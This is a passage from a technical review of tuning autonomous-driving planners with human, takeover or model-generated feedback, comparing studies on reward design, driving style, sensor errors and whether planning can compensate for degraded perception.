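The last version scored 11.94% higher than the pretrained planner and 4.07% higher than imitation alone, so imitation accounts for almost two-thirds of the gain. Without imitation, training on preferences added little to the score and moved the paths further from the ones people liked best. Training on the model's preferences gave a higher rater score than training on people's, but each scene had 11 pairs from the model and only three from people, so the comparison doesn't show that the model's preferences are better.

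Tuning of this kind can't correct errors in the planner's input. The planner receives the road map, the traffic lights and the tracks of other road users from Waymo's own systems. If the tracks omit a cyclist who is visible in the camera image, Gemini may still rate a path that slows down more highly. The planner then learns to slow down with no cyclist in its input, which could at most make it more cautious in all scenes with a similar map and similar traffic.

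### Tuning for a driving style

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a method from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The preferred style here is "aggressive" driving, such as overtaking a cyclist instead of following. The researchers sorted drivers' takeovers into six categories, including "too conservative", and used them to find scenes where driving styles differ.

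For each scene, the planner generates eight paths. The reward r of a path is higher the closer the path lies to the one that an aggressive human driver took. Training then compares each path with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If three paths have rewards of −1, −2 and −3, the first becomes more likely, the second stays about as likely as before and the third becomes less likely. An additional loss keeps the planner close to its earlier behaviour.

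Five annotators compared the tuned planner's paths with the original planner's in 199 scenes, without knowing which was which. They judged the tuned path at least as good a match for the style in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for ordinary supervised training on the same data. Both figures overstate the improvement because they count ties as successes and the researchers had picked scenes where the original planner departed clearly from the style.

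In ordinary driving, the average proposed path's distance from the human path fell from 1.04 to 0.91 m, while supervised training increased it to 1.23 m. But the proposals also became more alike, and the best one in each group was further from the human path than before.

A driving style learned in clear weather can be dangerous in fog. Suppose overtaking a cyclist takes six seconds at 15 m/s. If an oncoming car is travelling at the same speed, the manoeuvre needs 180 m of clear road, and a detector with a range of only 60 m can't confirm that the road is clear. Annotators' preference for overtaking would probably also depend on visibility, so a planner tuned on that preference would need the detector's current range as an input.

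### What a takeover teaches

Fleet operators can collect data on takeovers without surveying drivers, but a takeover often reflects the driver's preference. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites a study of everyday driving in which most takeovers started by drivers were voluntary, meaning the drivers wanted the car to behave differently but the situation didn't require them to step in.

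Drivers tend to make necessary takeovers late, and a planner that imitates recordings of them learns to brake just as late. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. It therefore shifted the driver's correction earlier by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. At 15 m/s, braking one second sooner leaves 15 m more to stop in.

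Some shifted paths ran off the road, so the researchers added the planner's own 32 proposals and random variations of them, then trained a second network to score all the candidates. For normal driving and the period after a takeover, they trained this scorer to rank the candidate closest to the recorded path highest. For the six seconds before a takeover, they trained it to rank the recorded path below the alternatives, with no label showing which alternative was right. The highest-scoring candidate replaced the recorded path as the training target only in those six seconds, and only if it scored clearly higher. This happened in about a third of the frames.

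In simulations reconstructed from real recordings, the success rate rose from 70.87% to 81.60%, compared with 75.30% for imitating the recordings directly. The gain was largest for left turns across oncoming traffic, where the rate rose from 43% to 72%.

Ren and colleagues trained only the layers that propose and select paths. In one test, the original planner braked for a pedestrian at 2.5 m/s² and hit them, while the tuned planner braked earlier, at up to 3.8 m/s², and let them cross. Because the original planner had reacted to the pedestrian, the frozen perception layers were probably passing on enough information, and the tuning corrected how the planner used it.

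Two related studies replace the driver with a program that reads every object's true position from a simulator. In *TakeAD*, by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), the program takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs sharply from the planner's. The planner first imitates the program's actions, then trains on pairs in which the program's action is preferred to its own. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use the second before each takeover. That second contains no corrective action to copy, so they take a model that both drives and writes text, and train it to produce warnings such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". The model's driving score rose by 4.93 points to 89.72.

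An expert program with perfect perception brakes even for a pedestrian whom fog hides from the camera, so a planner trained to imitate it has to copy an action whose reason is missing from the camera images. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists the mismatch between learner and expert among the field's open problems. Human drivers are closer to the camera because fog hides the pedestrian from them too, but then they may not take over at all.

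People can also train a real car from scratch this way. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a vehicle that started with an untrained policy and needed frequent takeovers at first. After 80,000 steps, it completed its route without help.

### Why a higher benchmark score made driving worse

An earlier section covers Zhu and colleagues' corrections for frozen detectors on new vehicles. They also adapted a planner to a new city, vehicle and camera. The human input was one ordinary 51-minute drive through a city centre, with no ratings or takeovers.

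They first resampled the camera images to match the planner's original camera, which raised the planner's benchmark score from 0.623 to 0.691 with its weights unchanged. Next, they fine-tuned the whole planner to imitate the human driver. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, they froze the planner and trained only a low-rank adapter. The table compares two rewards for that stage. Its benchmark scores cover only the streets reserved for testing, while the 0.691 covers the whole drive.

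| Training | Benchmark score of the planned paths | Success when driving | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of the human driver | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then the benchmark score as the reward | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then the human-anchored reward | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The benchmark scores a complete path several seconds long, but the car follows only the first half second before the planner makes a new one. When Zhu and colleagues made the start of recorded human paths 1 m/s faster, the score changed by less than 0.001. The reward therefore barely penalized the planner for starting too fast.

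After training on this reward, the planner's speed in the first half second of each plan was on average 0.70 m/s higher than the car's current speed. The car speeds up to follow the plan, and the next plan adds a further increase. Over seven plans, or about four seconds, the total increase could reach 4.9 m/s (18 km/h) if nothing in the scene made the planner slow down. Imitation had already raised the average excess per plan from 0.18 to 0.64 m/s, and the benchmark reward did not remove it.

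The human-anchored method scores what happens when the car repeatedly follows the start of its own plans. It replays the recorded camera frames but updates the car's speed and position according to those plans. The reward is

R = R_exec × (0.5 + 0.5·R_hum)

R_exec is the benchmark score of the path the car actually follows. R_hum is 1 if the first speed change is within 1 m/s of the range seen in human driving, and falls to 0 over the next 1 m/s. So a safe plan that speeds up more sharply than human drivers do loses up to half its reward. After this training, the offset was −0.07 m/s.

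The human anchor contributed little, since success was 94.4% with R_exec alone. Human driving mattered more in the imitation stage. Without that stage, the same reinforcement learning reached only 84.8% success and left the car stalled in 14% of events.

These percentages come from 90 simulated events of four seconds each, half of them chosen because the released planner had failed there. The test streets were different from the training streets, but both came from the same drive, so the experiment didn't test a change of weather. The benchmark reward doesn't always backfire. On the public NAVSIM benchmark, it raised success from 88.3% to 89.6%, while the human-anchored reward gave 90.9%.

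*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) also separates adapting to new sensors from choosing a path. Fixed rules convert Waymo's images to the camera geometry that a frozen driving model was trained on, and convert the model's path to suit the Waymo vehicle. Human ratings of 120 frames are used only to fit small controllers that set how strongly the model's reasoning influences its path.

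### "More to the left" with a turned lidar

Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, tested directly whether feedback on actions can make up for a sensor error. A simulated four-legged robot walks to a goal, guided by a lidar scan and the goal's position. The feedback says only in which direction to change an action, for example "more to the left". A separate network φ learns to predict this feedback, and the software applies it repeatedly to the direction a that the original policy has chosen:

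a_new = a + φ(s, a)

Here s is what the robot observes. The original policy doesn't change.

The researchers turned the lidar by 15°, which makes an obstacle 5 m away appear 1.3 m from its true position. In a second test, they moved the robot to a building with doorways, narrow corridors and obstacles thinner than those in training.

| Condition | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment, lidar straight | 93% | 2% |
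| Lidar turned by 15° | 72% | 24% |
| The same, with 500 pieces of feedback | 82% | 15% |
| New building, no adaptation | 68% | 4% |
| Feedback, direction changes up to 60° | 65% | 8% |
| Feedback, direction changes up to 180° | 61% | 21% |
| Route-planning program, changes up to 60° | 73% | 3% |
| Route-planning program, changes up to 180° | 93% | 3% |

When the lidar was rotated by 15°, feedback recovered about half of the lost success. Rotating the scan back, a correction of one number, would presumably have recovered all of it. The policy's error was harder to learn than the sensor's because the goal's position was still correct and only the obstacles appeared in the wrong place, so the right change of direction depended on where the obstacles were.

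Feedback made the robot worse in the new building. The last two rows show that small changes of direction weren't enough there, since even a program that plans good routes gained only five points when limited to 60°. Larger changes could have helped, but the feedback network didn't learn them well enough.

A program also gave the feedback in all these tests, although the researchers labelled it human in their tables. In a separate experiment, people gave 500 such answers in under 40 minutes, or about five seconds each. The method worked best for a real preference, which was the side on which the robot should pass obstacles. After about 500 answers, again from a program, the robot passed on the requested side in 96% of cases and reached its goal as often as before.

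### Adapting through the prompt

A planner can also adapt without any change to its weights. In *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL*, Khurram, Moeini and colleagues (2025) let a language model drive in the CARLA simulator. Once a second, the model receives a description of the lane, the car's speed, nearby vehicles and the weather, and chooses one of five actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes. It also gives its choice a reward between 0 and 1. The next prompt includes the earlier choices and their rewards, so the model can favour actions it rated highly.

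The model supplies the reward, rather than a person. In the published example, it generates a rationale that gentle acceleration suits a wet road, then assigns itself a reward of 0.76. The researchers measure safety separately, using the car's time to collision.

On one map with twice the usual traffic, the method raised the safety score from 0.54 to 1.00 in severe weather. It raised the score from 0.05 to 1.00 in clear weather on the same map, so most of the benefit seems to come from handling traffic. A simpler method in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer also reached 1.00 in severe weather.

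The test hardly involves perception, because the prompt gives the weather in words and takes its description of nearby vehicles from the simulator, so fog can't hide any of them. Khurram and colleagues write that they focused mainly on text input.

### What a planner can make up for

The table lists the changes that these studies tested.

| Study | Source of the judgement | Change between training and test |
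|---|---|---|
| *VL-DPO* | Vision-language model and human ratings | None tested separately |
| Li and colleagues | Aggressive human drivers | None tested separately |
| Ren and colleagues | Takeovers by drivers | None tested separately; three cities and different lidar layouts mixed |
| Liu and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | Program with perfect perception | Weather and towns mixed in one score |
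| Zhu and colleagues | Ordinary human driving | New city, vehicle and camera |
| *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* | Human ratings | New cameras and vehicle |
| Schiavi and colleagues | Simulated annotator | Lidar turned by 15°; new building |
| Khurram and colleagues | The driving model itself | Simulated weather, described in words |

None of these studies isolates the case of a real camera in real fog, so the argument that a planner can compensate for poor perception rests partly on reasoning.

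Driving more cautiously is the most promising way for a planner to compensate for degraded perception. Human feedback could teach it to drive slowly enough in fog to stop within the detector's shortened range, provided that the planner's input indicates the fog. But a lower speed helps avoid a cyclist only if the detector can find the cyclist at some distance.

A planner can also learn to compensate for a constant error. If the perception model overestimates every distance by 10%, the planner can start braking at an estimated 55 m instead of 50 m. As with a detector fine-tuned around a turned sensor, this adjustment causes errors once somebody recalibrates the camera. The results with the turned lidar suggest that even a constant sensor error can be difficult to correct at the planning stage.

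Human feedback cannot make a planner respond specifically to an object that is missing from its input. Let z be everything the planner receives and π(z) the path it chooses. If a faint cyclist does not affect z, then z is the same as on an empty road, and so is π(z). Any tuning of π that makes the car brake for this cyclist also makes it brake on the empty road. If one in 10,000 scenes with this same z contains a cyclist, feedback can only change how fast the car drives through all 10,000.

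The argument holds only if the planner's input contains no trace of the cyclist. The planner may still have a track of the cyclist from a second earlier, or its input may show the car ahead swerving. Feedback could train it to give such evidence more weight.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests with fixed planners, the rule-based planner caused a collision in 25.8% of events with the uncorrected detector, but in only 6.9% when it received the true objects. Nobody had tuned the planner to cope with the poor detector, so tuning it might close some of that gap. A second, learned planner succeeded in only 56.8% of events with the true objects and 60.7% with the corrected detector, which suggests that its own mistakes and chance mattered more than the remaining detection errors.

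### Whether end-to-end models escape the limit

In an end-to-end model, developers train perception and planning together for the final driving task. Guan and colleagues note that many such models still produce objects and maps along the way. What matters here is that an error in the path can change the visual layers. If w stands for their weights, z for the features they produce, τ for the path and L for the loss, then

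∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂τ · ∂τ/∂z · ∂z/∂w

With end-to-end training, the features z are no longer fixed. If the cyclist is faint but present in the image, training can change w until z differs from its value for an empty road, and the planner can then respond. This removes the limit in principle, except where the sensor recorded nothing.

Developers often keep the feedback away from the visual layers. Ren and colleagues froze these layers and left training the whole model to future work, and Zhu and colleagues put their adapter in the part that produces actions. An update then takes less computation and is less likely to worsen the detection of other objects, but the feedback cannot correct errors in the visual layers.

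Even when feedback reaches the visual layers, it is a weak training signal. A takeover shows that the car should have braked, but the frame may contain a faint cyclist, a lorry, a bridge and a wet road, and the model can reduce its loss by linking the braking to any of them. It would need many takeovers in different surroundings to single out the cyclist, whereas one bounding box around the cyclist marks the relevant pixels.

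Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind when they trained a planner to imitate human driving. The planner's input included the car's current acceleration, which shows when the driver has already begun to brake. The planner learned to slow down when the car was already slowing down, and relied less on the scene. They confirmed this by changing the acceleration while keeping the camera frames fixed. They then set that input to zero in half of the training examples and added noise to it in the rest.

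For a perception error, it may be better to use the takeover only to find the relevant few seconds of the recording. A reviewer can then label the cyclist's position in those frames to train the visual layers.
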